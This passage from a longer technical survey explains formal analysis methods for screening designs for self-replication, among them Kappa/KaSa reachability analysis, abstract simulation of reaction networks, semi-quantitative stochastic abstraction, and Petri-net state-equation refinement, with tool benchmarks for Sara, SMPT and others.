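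Real models can have too many possible complexes to list in practice. One model of the EGF pathway has 66 rules and about 10¹⁹ possible complexes, and a computer listing a billion of them per second would need over 300 years. Salazar, Feret and Petrov (2026) note that translating a Kappa model into a finite network of ordinary reactions takes a lot of computation and is sometimes impossible.

### Cutting complexes into views

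In *Abstract Interpretation of Cellular Signalling Networks*, Danos, Feret and colleagues (2008) avoid listing every complex by describing each agent separately. An agent's *local view* records the state of each of its sites and, for each bond, the kind of agent and site at the other end. It does not record which individual agent is there or its state. In the invented example, a receptor has 1,024 phosphate patterns and is either paired or unpaired, so 2,048 views replace 525,824 complexes.

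The analysis has three stages:

1. Cut the starting complexes into views.
2. Apply the rules to the views. If the collection contains a view that fits each agent in a rule's condition, add the views that the rule would produce. Repeat until nothing new appears.
3. Treat every complex that can be assembled from the collected views as possible.

Cutting is the abstraction map α and reassembly is the concretisation map γ, in the terms used for M. A model has only finitely many possible views and the second stage never removes any, so that stage reaches a fixed point without widening. Danos and colleagues prove that the assembled set contains every complex the rules can produce.

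The third stage need not list the complexes either. If a half-assembled complex contains a path from one bond to another of exactly the same kind, the stretch between them can be repeated any number of times. The set of admitted complexes is then infinite, and the program can stop listing along that path. If no such path can arise, the set is finite and can be counted.

The method also ignores how many copies of each agent there are. Danos and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of every kind of agent in the starting mixture, which they consider safe because rules seldom need many copies of the same thing. The assumption is reasonable for a cell with thousands of copies of a protein, but less so for a workshop with five controllers.

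Even views can become too numerous, since their number grows exponentially with the number of sites on an agent. Danos and colleagues borrowed Astrée's technique of grouping variables. They split an agent's sites into smaller groups, after checking against the rules that the split would not change the result.

### A complex that is admitted but cannot form

Consider two proteins, A and B, each with one site, which can both bind and carry a phosphate. Write pA and pB for the versions with a phosphate, and A–B for a bound pair. This example, which Feret (2025), in *Rule-based Modeling*, uses in his course on the method, has three rules:

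- A + B → A–B
- A–B → pA–B
- A–B → A–pB

Free A and free B can bind to form A–B, and either partner can then gain a phosphate. Both can never have one, because each phosphate rule requires a pair that has none. The reachable complexes are therefore A, B, A–B, pA–B and A–pB.

The analysis collects these views:

| Round | New views |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, free; B, free |
| 1 | A, bound to a B; B, bound to an A |
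| 2 | pA, bound to a B; pB, bound to an A |
| 3 | none |

Reassembly then joins any A-type view that needs a B to any B-type view that needs an A. This gives the three real pairs and a spurious one, pA–pB. The view of pA came from a pair whose B had no phosphate, but it records only that the partner was a B.

If pA–pB were the complex that carries out copying, a screen based on local views would reject this harmless design. Using intervals led to a similar error with M.

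A wider view that includes the partner's state would fix this case, but no fixed width is enough for every model. Danos and colleagues construct a model in which identical units link into chains, and every chain of two or more units contains a phosphate that can move from unit to unit. Each view covers a limited stretch, and in a long enough chain any such stretch could lack phosphate. Views of any fixed width therefore also admit long chains with no phosphate.

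### When there are no false positives

Local views are exact for some models, meaning that every complex they admit can form. The test uses a *swap*, which exchanges partners between two bonds of the same kind. If both are A–B bonds, for example, each A ends up bound to the other's B. No agent's view changes, so the analysis cannot distinguish the complexes before the swap from those after it. Danos and colleagues prove that views can describe a set of complexes exactly if and only if swaps never produce a complex outside the set. When the reachable set has this property, the analysis finds exactly that set.

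The A and B model fails the test. Swapping partners between pA–B and A–pB produces pA–pB, which is unreachable.

Checking the swap condition directly would require knowing the reachable complexes, so Danos and colleagues give conditions that are easier to check. The starting agents must be unattached, and each rule must make a single change, such as forming one bond. In addition:

- *Local tests.* A rule's conditions may concern only the agents that it changes. The rule A–B → pA–B breaks this condition because it changes A but also requires B to have no phosphate.
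- *No interference between binding rules.* If an A in state s can bind a B in state t, and an A in state s′ can bind a B in state t′, then an A in state s must also be able to bind a B in state t′. A model in which proteins with a phosphate bind only to proteins without one breaks this condition, and the analysis wrongly admits pairs in which both have a phosphate.
- *No rings.* No admitted complex may contain a closed loop of bonds. In one counterexample, single units join the end of a chain and the chain never closes, but the analysis admits rings of every length.

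The proof that these conditions are enough works by swapping bonds. Suppose two reachable complexes each contain an A–B bond. The interference condition guarantees that, at the point where those bonds formed, each A could have bound the other's B instead. The remaining steps are still possible after this swap, because each step depends only on the views of the agents it changes, and the swap leaves all views unchanged. Those steps produce the swapped complexes, which are therefore reachable too. The ban on rings deals with bonds in the same complex, where a swap could otherwise split off a loop.

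Danos and colleagues used a laptop-class 2 GHz processor to test the analysis on three models of growth-factor signalling built for other purposes. They also ran a cruder analysis that treats each site separately, much as intervals treat each number separately.

| Model | Rules | Complexes found with views | Complexes found with separate sites | Time to compute views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early EGF pathway | 39 | 356 | 14,374 | 0.08 s |
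| Early FGF (fibroblast growth factor) pathway | 42 | 79,080 | 709,698 | 0.06 s |
| Larger EGF pathway | 66 | about 10¹⁹ | about 10²⁵ | 0.08 s |

Counting the 10¹⁹ complexes took another 0.04 seconds, while listing the 79,080 in the FGF model took 85 seconds.

The view-based counts are exact for all three models, but not all the rules as written met the conditions for proving this, often because they mentioned sites that made no difference. A program used the results of the analysis to remove the redundant conditions from the rules automatically. For the few rules that still failed, the researchers added rules by hand for changes that the model could already make in several steps. A screen could skip this work and still be sound, losing only the assurance that an alarm refers to a complex that can form.

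Feret remarks that the known systems with false positives seem biologically meaningless. Danos and colleagues speculate that evolution may favour local networks because they work without finely tuned conditions. This is encouraging for biology but weak evidence about engineered designs, whose makers may deliberately use rings or make one part's action depend on another part's state. Kappa can also represent Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, so no analysis can be exact for every Kappa model.

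### Patterns that span two proteins

*Reachability analysis via orthogonal sets of patterns* (Feret and Ly, 2016) extended the method to properties that relate two proteins. In one example, a transport protein E picks up a protein D in the cytoplasm, the main body of the cell, and carries it into the nucleus. The two bind only in the cytoplasm and enter the nucleus together, so a bound pair is always in the same compartment. Local views lose this property because they include a bound D in the cytoplasm and a bound E in the nucleus, which reassembly joins across the nuclear boundary.

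The extension replaces the views of a protein with a set of *patterns*, which are partly specified complexes. The set is *orthogonal* if each occurrence of the protein, in any possible mixture, matches exactly one pattern in the set. An analyst builds such a set by splitting cases, and can stop splitting wherever more detail is not worth the extra work.

Another example has proteins F and G, which can bind to each other at two sites, x and y. For F, the cases are:

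- x is free
- x is bound and y is free
- x and y are bound to the same G
- x and y are bound to two different Gs

The rules allow a second bond only between proteins that already share one, and the analysis proves that the last case never occurs. To show that no G is bound to two different Fs, the analysis needs a separate set of patterns for G.

The same idea removes the false alarm in the A and B example. If the patterns for A include its partner's phosphate, pA–pB becomes a separate case. The three rules produce only A–B, pA–B and A–pB, so the analysis never adds pA–pB to the collection.

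Tracking every combination would again produce too many cases, so a preliminary analysis uses the rules to choose which patterns to track. It looks for sites that a rule mentions together on one protein, sites on two proteins that are bound together after a rule acts, and pairs of proteins that can bind in more than one way. To save more time, the program checks each protein's surroundings separately instead of deciding whether a whole complex could exist. Both choices can add false alarms, but neither can cause the program to miss a reachable pattern.

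### KaSa and dead rules

This method is the core of KaSa, the static analyser for Kappa. Feret and Ly timed it on a 3 GHz laptop:

| Model | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EGF receptor | 20 | 0.021 s |
| TGFβ, a signalling protein, outside the cell | 102 | 0.66 s |
| Wnt signalling | 1,390 | 12.4 s |

The two larger models were still under development, and their makers used KaSa to check each new version for consistency and to find missing parts.

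One of its most useful outputs is a list of *dead rules*, which can never apply because no reachable mixture meets their conditions. Feret gives the example of a rule that detaches the protein SHC from a receptor site that has no phosphate. In that model, the site always has a phosphate when something is attached to it, so the rule is dead and probably reflects a mistake by the modeller. The analysis may miss some dead rules, but every rule it reports as dead is dead. *KaSa* (2018) lists further warnings, including one about protein changes that may be irreversible.

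KaSa also reports whether chains of unlimited length might form. Boutillier, Faure de Pebeyre and Feret (2018) made this check more precise by discarding links that the reachability analysis had already ruled out.

A newer version updates its results as the modeller edits the model, without starting from scratch. According to Kappa-Dev's *Incremental Kasa*, users can switch individual rules on and off and see which conclusions change. The newer version is on a separate development branch, which the developers plan to merge into the main program for version 5.0.

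### Screening for a copying complex

Nobody seems to have used KaSa to screen for replication, so the following is an inference from how it works. Suppose a design can make a copy only by first forming a certain complex, such as a template held by the machinery that reads it. If KaSa proves that this complex is unreachable, the model can never make a copy, and the design passes even on the strict any-copy reading.

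*Incremental KaSa* (Ghuidini and Feret, 2026) demonstrates the necessary technique on a different question. In its example, a modeller wants to be sure that three receptors never link in a row, so she adds a fictitious rule that requires three receptors linked this way and changes nothing. If KaSa reports the rule as dead, the arrangement is impossible.

In the demonstration, KaSa first reports the rule as dead. The modeller then adds four rules for breaking bonds, and the proof fails. Either the analysis has become too imprecise or three receptors really can link. Switching off the new rules one at a time shows that only one of them matters, a rule that separates paired receptors. The modeller replaces it with a version that applies only when two other sites on each receptor are free, and KaSa again proves the fictitious rule dead. (The original rule probably let a receptor release its partner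 at one site while still holding it at another, which left room for a third.)

A replication screen would put the copying complex in the fictitious rule. The rule's condition can be a pattern, so one short rule can cover every complex that contains a template bound to its reader, however large the rest is. A looser pattern covers more ways of copying but raises more false alarms, and the guarantee applies only to the patterns that someone thought to include.

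Some designs would need an extra label. M is present from the start, so checking whether a complete M can appear would not show whether a new one can be built. A modeller could give every machine a site marked "original" or "built" and check whether a complete machine marked "built" is reachable. The results would match those of the present-or-absent analysis, in which M passes without controllers and raises an alarm with five.

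Other Kappa tools can help determine whether an alarm is real. The platform that Boutillier, Maasha and colleagues describe combines KaSa with a simulator and a "story extractor", which traces how an event came about. Feret and Ly recommend this kind of causal analysis for checking alarms. Salazar and colleagues estimate the probability of a behaviour from many simulated runs, which can confirm that a copying complex forms.

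KaSa could also help when designers are unsure about a process. Feret and Ghidini (2025), in *Reachability Analysis for Parametric Rule-Based Models*, extended the analysis to incomplete models, in which yes-or-no parameters determine whether certain rules apply. The results show how the model's properties depend on those parameters. For M, one parameter could stand for the print head's suspected ability to make controllers. If M started without controllers, the screen could then report that the design passes only if the print head lacks that ability, so an engineer would know to check for it.

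Reachability analysis does not count complexes, so it cannot show how many copies a design can make. It raises the same alarm whether M stops at six machines or fills the building. Its warning about unlimited chains does not show the number of copies either, because it concerns the size of a single complex. A chain can grow forever without copying anything, and a replicator made of three proteins would never trigger the warning. Bounding quantities takes a separate analysis. *Model reduction of infinite rule-based models* (Feret, 2025) proposes one for models with endless chains, which uses differential equations for the upper and lower limits to calculate ranges for the amounts of chosen patterns over time.

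## Reaction networks with unknown rates

KaSa can prove that a copying complex never forms. If the complex can form, whether its numbers grow depends on the reaction rates. Suppose each copier makes another at rate c per hour and breaks down at rate l per hour. The population x then follows dx/dt = (c − l)x, so it grows without limit if c is larger than l and dies away if l is larger. A design may list both processes without giving either rate, or give only a range. In this section, replication means unbounded growth, so to rule it out a screen must prove that c − l is never positive.

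### Signs and intervals

The coarsest description of a number is its sign. The signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product, but not always the sign of their sum. Adding a negative number to 3 can give a negative result (3 − 5), zero (3 − 3) or a positive result (3 − 2). The sign domain therefore has to allow any sign for c − l, so a screen that used only signs would raise an alarm for every copier that can also break down.

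Intervals are more useful if someone has measured the rates. Suppose copying runs at 0.1 to 0.2 per hour and loss at 0.3 to 0.4. The lowest net rate combines the slowest copying with the fastest loss, 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the highest combines the fastest copying with the slowest loss, 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Even the highest net rate is negative, which proves that the population declines. It at least halves every seven hours, even if the rates drift within their ranges.

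Now suppose the tests only show that loss lies between 0.15 and 0.4. The net rate then lies between −0.3 and 0.05, so the screen raises an alarm. The alarm may well be real, because a copier with a copying rate of 0.2 and a loss rate of 0.15 doubles its numbers about every 14 hours. If the two rates can vary independently, the interval is exact, and a better abstract domain would not remove the alarm. To clear it, someone has to measure the loss rate again and show that it stays above 0.2.

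Intervals can still raise a false alarm when the rates move together. Suppose heat speeds up both processes, and loss always runs at one and a half times the copying rate. Copying at 0.1 to 0.2 then comes with loss at 0.15 to 0.3, and the true net rate lies between −0.1 and −0.05. Intervals lose this link and give −0.2 to 0.05. An octagon could store the fact that c − l never exceeds −0.05. (When several kinds of item make one another, as in a factory, a matrix of rates takes the place of c − l.)

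### Where the earlier sign method lost information

In a larger network, each substance has its own equation, which adds the speeds of the reactions that make it and subtracts the speeds of those that use it up. *Reaction Networks to Boolean Networks* presents a method for simulating such equations without precise starting concentrations. The method uses signs to record whether each substance is present and whether its concentration is rising, falling or unchanged. A constraint solver then finds every combination of signs that the equations allow and every possible step between them, which together form a finite graph. The method works on models from the public BioModels database.

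This approach is too coarse for many purposes. *Abstract Simulation of Reaction Networks* (Fabri, Niehren and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a single substance, A. One reaction makes A at a constant rate of 1, and another uses it up at a rate equal to its concentration, so dA/dt = 1 − A. At a concentration of 1, the two reactions cancel and A stays constant. The sign method correctly starts with A present and unchanged. But for the next state it has to subtract one positive number from another, so it allows A to rise, fall or stay the same.

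The method gives the same three options for A whether an increasing amount of an activator speeds up production or an increasing amount of an inhibitor slows it. Fabri and colleagues conclude that the method captures nothing useful about the dynamics of a substance that active reactions both make and use up. Any copier that can break down is such a substance.

### Separating a change from its cause

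The 2026 method keeps two facts about every quantity, including reaction speeds and rates of change. One is its sign, and the other is the direction in which it is about to move. The extra fact settles all three versions of the example, starting from a moment when A is steady:

| Version | Production | Consumption | dA/dt | What A does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | steady | steady | zero and steady | stays the same |
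| Activator increasing | rising | steady | zero and rising | rises |
| Inhibitor increasing | falling | steady | zero and falling | falls |

In the activator case, production is rising and consumption is steady, so their difference, dA/dt, is rising. Subtraction alone would not determine the sign of dA/dt, but A is steady at this moment, so the method takes dA/dt to be zero. Since dA/dt is rising from zero, it must become positive, so A increases next.

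Inferring a zero derivative from a steady concentration needs care, because the two are not equivalent even in ordinary calculus. The derivative gives the net effect of the reactions at an instant, which causes the change, while the direction describes whether the concentration then rises, falls or stays steady. For example, t² has derivative zero at t = 0 but rises immediately afterwards.

The same thing happens in a chain of reactions. Suppose one reaction makes A at rate 1, another turns A into B at a rate equal to A's concentration, and neither A nor B is present at the start. At time zero the derivative of B is zero because there is no A, but at every later time, however early, there is some B. In the exact solution, A and B therefore change from absent to present in the same step, which hides the fact that B comes from A.

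Fabri and colleagues restore the order by altering the solutions. Whenever the direction and the derivative would not match, they hold the substance constant for a short delay, then let it follow the equations again. The delay must be short enough that no sign or direction changes during it. They call the resulting curves *causal continuous predictions*. In the chain example they use a delay of 0.5 time units, so A is already present when B begins to form. At time 1, the exact solution has about 0.37 units of B and the delayed one about 0.26.

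### Rabbits and foxes

The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey is closer to a screening problem, because rabbits copy themselves. With R for rabbits, F for foxes and every rate constant set to 1, the equations are

dR/dt = R − RF and dF/dt = RF − F.

With 10 rabbits and 2 foxes, the rabbits decline at a rate of 10 and the foxes increase at a rate of 18. As long as both species are present, the populations either cycle forever or stay constant.

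For this model, the earlier sign method produces a graph with 92 arrows, and the new method produces one with 29. Directions remove many impossible steps. For instance, when rabbits are steady and foxes are increasing, births are steady and kills are rising, so the rabbits must decline next. The earlier method also allows them to increase or stay the same. Only 17 of the 29 arrows come from the causal continuous predictions, so the other 12 are still spurious.

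A screen for unbounded growth would still have to reject the rabbits. Signs cannot express an upper limit, so "present and rising" describes both a population that will soon level off and one that will double forever. The equations do imply a limit, because R − ln R + F − ln F stays constant along every solution, just as M + C did for the machine. If there are 10 rabbits and 2 foxes at the start, both populations stay below 10.4. A similar quantity exists for any positive rate constants, so in this model rabbits that live with foxes never grow without limit, whatever the rates. Without foxes, dR/dt = R and the rabbits grow exponentially.

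### Which solutions the guarantee covers

The soundness theorem of Fabri and colleagues applies to causal continuous predictions. The method computes every step in sign or direction that such a curve makes, leaving out its delays. By definition, these curves include exact solutions of the differential equations that never need a delay, but not all exact solutions. A population that peaks and then declines needs a delay at the peak, where its derivative is zero although it is about to fall, so the theorem covers the rabbits' cycle only in a slightly delayed form.

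In the chain example the delay can be arbitrarily short, so the exact and delayed curves can be very close. The signs would plausibly be the same, but this closeness does not prove it, and Fabri and colleagues leave the direct treatment of differential equations to future work. For now, a screen using this method would be sound only for the delayed model.

*Reconciling qualitative, abstract, and scalable modeling of biological networks* (Paulevé, Kolčák and colleagues, 2020) offers a stronger guarantee with its *most permissive* semantics for Boolean networks. In these networks, each component is either on or off, and a logical rule determines its next value. The usual semantics update either all components or only one at each step. The most permissive semantics adds an in-between stage while a component is switching, during which other components may respond to it as either on or off. This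 allows for cases where one reaction needs only a little of a substance and another needs a lot.

Fabri and colleagues describe the most permissive semantics as the only earlier qualitative method guaranteed to include the continuous behaviour, but they consider it overly general for reaction networks because it doesn't use the particular form of the networks' equations. They give no arrow count for it on the rabbits and foxes, so it is hard to judge how many more false alarms it would raise. For now, it is the safer choice for a screen, provided someone translates the network into logical rules correctly.

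### Counting molecules in levels

Differential equations treat amounts as continuous, which is misleading when a few molecules decide the outcome. Češka and Křetínský (2019), in *Semi-Quantitative Abstraction and Analysis of Chemical Reaction Networks*, count molecules in whole numbers and model reactions as happening at random times. They group the counts of each kind of molecule into levels, such as 0, 1–5, 6–20, and 21 or more. Zero always has its own level, so the abstraction shows which reactions have the molecules they need.

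An arrow leads from one level to another if a reaction can take at least one count in the first level to a count in the second. The arrow's rate is an interval that covers all the possible rates. This first step is a sound over-approximation, so if the level "21 or more" is unreachable, the count never exceeds 20.

For a copier, however, that level is almost always reachable. The level 6–20 contains 20, and one more copy makes 21, so the arrow to the next level exists whatever the rates are. The screen would therefore raise an alarm even for the tank in which loss is always faster than copying. The arrow isn't spurious, because reactions happen at random times and copies can outnumber losses for a while by chance. With copying at 0.2 and loss at 0.3, the chance that one copier's descendants ever number ten at the same time is just under 1%.

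The sound version also gives little information about decline. Češka and Křetínský consider molecules that each break down at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per second and are not replaced. A population of 20 falls to five in less than four hours on average. The abstraction cannot show that the population ever reaches five, because a molecule can break down and leave the count within 6–20, and the abstraction sets no limit on how often this happens.

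They add four heuristic steps to get useful predictions. The last column below is an inference about what each step could cause a replication screen to miss.

| Step | What it does | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Replaces a series of reactions within a level with one jump to another level | Growth that depends on different reactions alternating |
| Representative values | Uses one count for a whole level, such as 13 for 6–20 | Growth that only starts near the edge of a level |
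| Population caps | Takes a maximum count for each molecule from the user | Growth beyond the cap |
| Pruning | Follows the fastest reactions, and slower ones only where they are the likeliest way out of a repeating cycle | Rare routes to a copy |

The caps cause the most trouble for screening, because they assume the kind of limit that the screen is supposed to prove. Češka and Křetínský suggest trying a higher cap if the system has a significant chance of reaching the last level. This helps but still misses unlikely growth. They give no exact error guarantees, because computing them would take almost as much work as a conventional analysis, but the probabilities approach the correct ones as the levels become finer.

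Their hardest test is a model of a viral infection that begins with one RNA molecule. In a fraction of a second, the analysis predicts that the amount of RNA grows over roughly 200 days. It also gives a chance of a few per cent that the RNA drops to zero along the way, and of a few tenths of a per cent that the infection dies out. Much slower methods don't agree closely with one another. One gives a probability of around 20% that there is no RNA at day 200, and another gives around 3%. Rough estimates like these can help a biologist explain what usually happens, but they are not a basis for clearing a design.

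### Bounding the chance that copying stops

*Abstract Interpretation for Probabilistic Termination of Biological Systems* (Gori and Levi, 2009) shows that an analysis can bound probabilities and still be sound. It replaces counts with intervals, so a single analysis covers many starting mixtures. The analysis gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the system *terminates*, meaning that it reaches a state that no reaction can change.

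Their example has two types of molecule, X and Y. When an X meets a Y, both become X or both become Y with equal probability, so each type copies itself by converting the other. Starting from one X and two Ys, the mixture ends up all X or all Y with probability 1.

Suppose instead that there are one or two of each. After an X converts a Y, there are two or three Xs and either no Y or one. This description includes both finished mixtures, which have no Y left, and unfinished ones. The probability of a further reaction is 0 for a finished mixture and 1 for an unfinished one, so the analysis can only give the interval from 0 to 1. The limits on the probability of termination also become 0 and 1, so they provide no information.

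Gori and Levi therefore split the description into one state with no Y and another with one Y. Each starting mixture leads to only one of them, so the analysis treats them as mutually exclusive. Otherwise it would allow an impossible case in which each state has probability one half and no Y ever converts an X. With this refinement, both limits are exactly 1, so every mixture in the range terminates with probability 1.

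Gori and Levi prove that the procedure is sound, including a shortcut that reduces computation but gives looser limits. The analysis would also require widening to handle a population that can keep growing. It assumes that the rates are known, but Gori and Levi expect it could easily be adapted to cover a set of possible rates.

For the tank of copiers, such an extension might report limits on the probability that one copier's descendants die out. In the standard theory of random births and deaths, this probability is 1 if loss is at least as fast as copying, and the loss rate divided by the copying rate otherwise. For copying at 0.1 to 0.2 and loss at 0.15 to 0.4, the lowest value is 0.15/0.2, so the limits are 75% and 100%. A sound screen would have to reject this design, because up to one start in four could lead to unlimited growth. If the tank starts with ten copiers, the lower limit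 falls to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

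## Petri nets: counting parts and refining from counterexamples

A population of copiers can grow only while it has the parts for another copy, however fast its reactions are. Petri nets model this constraint. They count parts in whole numbers, leave out rates, and let any process run whenever its inputs are available, so a limit that holds for a Petri net holds at any speed. As before, replication means unbounded growth, except in one example where the question is only whether a first machine can appear.

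### The state equation

A Petri net has *places*, which hold *tokens*, and *transitions*, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. In a production network, each place stands for a type of item, each token for one item, and each transition for a process. A process can run only if every place it draws on holds enough tokens.

Machine M from the first example needs three places, for machines, bodies and controllers. Feedstock never runs out, so it doesn't need a place. Printing takes a token from the machine place, puts it back, and adds a token to the body place. Assembly takes one token from each place and puts two in the machine place.

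A process changes the counts by the same amounts every time it runs. After p printings and a assemblies, starting from one machine and five controllers, the numbers of machines, bodies and controllers must therefore be

m = 1 + a, b = p − a, c = 5 − a.

The general form is

final counts = initial counts + N × x,

where N is the stoichiometric matrix and the list x gives the number of runs of each process. This is called the *state equation*. Every reachable state satisfies it, because any real sequence of runs has some number of runs of each process, and adding up their effects gives the final state.

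To look for a limit on replication, an analyst can use a solver to find the largest m that the equation allows when no count is negative. Here it is six, as before. Adding the first and third formulas also gives the earlier total, m + c = 6. In general, any weighted total that no process changes can be derived from the state equation.

The equation is exact for M, because every solution describes a state that M can reach by doing all the printing first and then all the assembly. In other nets, the equation can have solutions that no sequence of runs achieves. It adds up the effects of the runs, so it doesn't record their order. The matrix contains only net changes, so it also omits any item that a process uses and returns. For example, the printing column has a zero for machines, and it would have the same zero if bodies printed themselves.

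### A machine from no machine

Now suppose the workshop starts with one body, one controller and no machine. The state equation becomes

m = a, b = 1 + p − a, c = 1 − a.

With one assembly and no printing, the equation gives one machine, no bodies and no controllers, so it permits a machine to appear. This is impossible in the model, because assembly needs an existing machine. The equation misses this requirement because the matrix records only the net change in machines from each assembly, which is an increase of one.

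The missing argument uses a siphon, which is a set of item types such that every process making a member also uses a member. Once a siphon is empty, it stays empty. Printing and assembly are the only processes that output a machine, and both also need a machine as input, so the set {M} is a siphon. It is empty at the start, so no machine ever appears, no matter how many bodies and controllers are present.

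In *Applying CEGAR to the Petri Net State Equation*, Wimmel and Wolf (2012) give an even smaller example, in which a single process takes one token from a place and puts it back. If the place is empty, the process can't run, but the equation allows any number of runs because they leave the token count unchanged. They also note that the equation is exact for nets without cycles, in which no item contributes, even indirectly, to a process that makes or returns it. This helps little in screening for replication, because any replicator's net contains a cycle.

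### Solving, ordering and constraining

Wimmel and Wolf's method repairs the state equation step by step, using the refinement loop (CEGAR) that Clarke and colleagues published in 2000. Here the abstraction is the state equation, a counterexample is a list of run counts instead of a path, and refinement adds inequalities instead of splitting states. The method checks whether a net can reach a given target state:

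1. *Solve.* An integer-programming solver looks for whole numbers of runs that satisfy the equation for the target, using as few runs in total as possible. If the first equation has no solution, the target is unreachable.
2. *Order.* A search tries to put these runs into a workable order. If it succeeds, the target is reachable, and the ordered runs are a path to it.
3. *Constrain.* If some runs remain blocked in every order, the method adds inequalities that exclude this solution and solves again.

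One of the two kinds of inequality, the *jump constraint*, limits how many times one process runs, which pushes the solver towards a different minimal solution. For instance, the first solution might include casting a body in a workshop that has no mould. Requiring fewer than one casting leads the solver to a solution that prints the body instead.

An *increment constraint* requires extra runs that supply whatever the blocked runs lack. The target hasn't changed, so the extra runs must have no net effect, and the items they supply must be returned. For example, suppose the workshop without a machine has a deposit D and can rent a machine with it (D → M) or return a machine and get the deposit back (M → D). The target is one machine and the deposit, with no bodies or controllers.

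The shortest solution is one assembly. It is blocked for lack of a machine, so the method looks for other processes that increase the number of machines. It finds renting and adds the constraint

number of rentals ≥ 1.

The shortest solution is now one rental, one assembly and one return, and these steps can be carried out in that order. The rented machine makes a copy of itself and then goes back to its owner. Here the refinement has confirmed the alarm by finding a real route to a copy.

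If renting isn't available, no other process increases the number of machines, so the increment constraint becomes 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. A jump constraint that allows fewer than one assembly also fails, because the target needs exactly one. No solutions remain, so the target is unreachable, which matches the result from the siphon.

In larger nets, blocked processes may be waiting for one another. The method builds a graph that links each blocked process to the items it lacks and the items it would add. It then finds groups of items that blocked processes outside the group cannot supply. Any missing tokens for such a group must come from processes that are not blocked. The method estimates how many tokens the group needs. This estimate never exceeds the true minimum, so it never excludes a real path, but if it is too low, the method needs another round. Jump constraints could exclude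 a real path by contradicting a later loan, so the method replaces them with minimum run counts before it adds an increment constraint.

Wimmel and Wolf prove that if the target is reachable, some series of these constraints leads to a solution that works, so a search that exhausts the possibilities without finding one proves the target unreachable. The search may never end, because there can be infinitely many loans to try. The method therefore abandons a loan when its runs cannot happen or do not bring any blocked process closer to running. On one test net with an unreachable target and infinitely many solutions to the equation, the full method finished in 0.4 seconds, while the version without this pruning had produced no answer after a day.

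### How the method performed

Wimmel and Wolf built the method into a program called Sara and compared it with LoLA, which searches the states of a net and was possibly the fastest tool of its kind at the time.

| Problems | Sara | LoLA |
|---|---|---|
| 590 business processes | all solved in 198 s | 573 solved in 24 min, 17 unsolved |
| 4 nets from software verification | all solved almost at once | 3 solved almost at once, 1 ran out of memory |
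| 776 questions about one net with 485 places | 26 s | 41 s |
| 5 biochemical networks | 3 solved in under 1 s, 2 in about half an hour | some unsolved |
| Artificial nets that move more and more tokens per step | 0.1, 3.3, 32, 180 and 699 s for the first five | under 3 s |

Sara did best on unreachable targets, the case that matters most for a replication screen. A tool that lists states has to go through all of them to show that a target is unreachable, while Sara sometimes needs only one equation with no solution. Other cases took far more work, and the hardest business process required 12,278 calls to the solver. In the 2011 Model Checking Contest, an annual competition for Petri-net tools, Sara answered most questions in under a second but ran out of memory on two.

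On the artificial nets in the last row, Sara's running time rose exponentially as each step used or made more tokens at once. The same problem could affect the design of a machine that needs 2,000 identical fasteners, although an analyst could count the fasteners in boxes of 2,000 if nothing else in the design uses them.

When the equation has solutions but the target is unreachable, Sara can also report which places ran short of tokens and by how many. For the workshop without a machine, it would report one missing machine. This would help a screener because it identifies what must be kept out of the workshop for the clearance to remain valid.

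### The cost of an exact answer

Reachability in Petri nets is decidable, unlike most questions about computer programs. Ernst Mayr and S. Rao Kosaraju found algorithms in the early 1980s that give the right answer for every net. Richard Lipton had proved in 1976 that any such algorithm needs at least exponential memory in the worst case.

*Property Directed Reachability for Generalized Petri Nets* (Amat, Dal Zilio and Hujsa, 2022) reports that later work proved the problem Ackermann-complete, so the time an exact algorithm needs in the worst case can grow about as fast as the Ackermann function. This function grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Its values are 3, 7 and 61 when both inputs are 1, 2 and 3 respectively, but when both are 4, the value has too many digits to write down.

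Coverability is the easier problem of deciding whether a net can reach a state with *at least* certain amounts of each item. The any-copy reading of replication is a coverability question, since it requires only that there can at some point be two or more machines. A screen has to solve the harder problem if it checks for exact amounts, such as two machines with no bodies left over.

These results concern the worst nets of each size, and many practical nets are much easier. But they mean that no algorithm can be fast on every net, so recent tools run several incomplete methods side by side.

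### Newer tools

*Symbolic and Structural Model-Checking* (Thierry-Mieg, 2021) describes one such combination, which won the 2020 contest for reachability questions by a clear margin. The program first simplifies the net using a set of 22 rules. One part then uses the state equation and other constraints to try to prove that the forbidden states are unreachable, while another explores the net at random, at up to millions of states per second, to look for a forbidden state. The first part over-approximates the reachable states and the second under-approximates them. Failed proofs from the first part can guide the random search.

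Thierry-Mieg adds several constraints that restore what the equation loses. One uses *traps*, the reverse of siphons. Any process that takes from a trap also adds to it, so a trap that contains an item at the start is never empty. If the solver returns a state in which such a trap is empty, the program adds a constraint to exclude that state. *Causality constraints* require that if a process needs more of an item than the initial stock contains, some other process that adds to that item runs earlier.

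A causality constraint is enough to show that assembly can never run in the workshop without a machine. Assembly needs a machine, there is none in stock, and no other process increases the number of machines. The constraints still describe an over-approximation, because they cover only the first run of each process and treat each input separately, so they cannot ensure that all the inputs are available at the same moment.

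SMPT, a tool by Amat and colleagues, works backwards from the forbidden states to states that lead to them. It generalises each of these to a family of states and tries to exclude the whole family. Like abstract interpretation, SMPT looks for a description of the reachable states that no step leads out of, but it builds this description around the forbidden states it has to exclude.

Whether SMPT finishes can depend on how it generalises from a counterexample. In one small net, a pile starts with one token and changes by two at a time, so it never becomes empty. When SMPT tries to prove this, it excludes 0, then 2 because 2 leads to 0, then 4, and so on forever. With an option that covers any number of repetitions of a step, it excludes all the even numbers at once.

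Amat and colleagues compared the tools on this net and four others, which they designed to be difficult although none has more than about ten places or transitions. The forbidden states are unreachable in all five. Some of the nets contain processes that use an item and return it, as printing does with M. The table gives times in seconds.

| Net | SMPT | ITS-Tools | LoLA | Tapaal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
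| Murphy | 0.75 | over 1 h | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| PGCD | 0.11 | 139.08 | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| CryptoMiner | 0.19 | 5.92 | over 1 h | 0.18 |
| Parity | 0.40 | 3.36 | 0.01 | 4.16 |
| Process | 83.39 | over 1 h | 0.03 | 0.18 |

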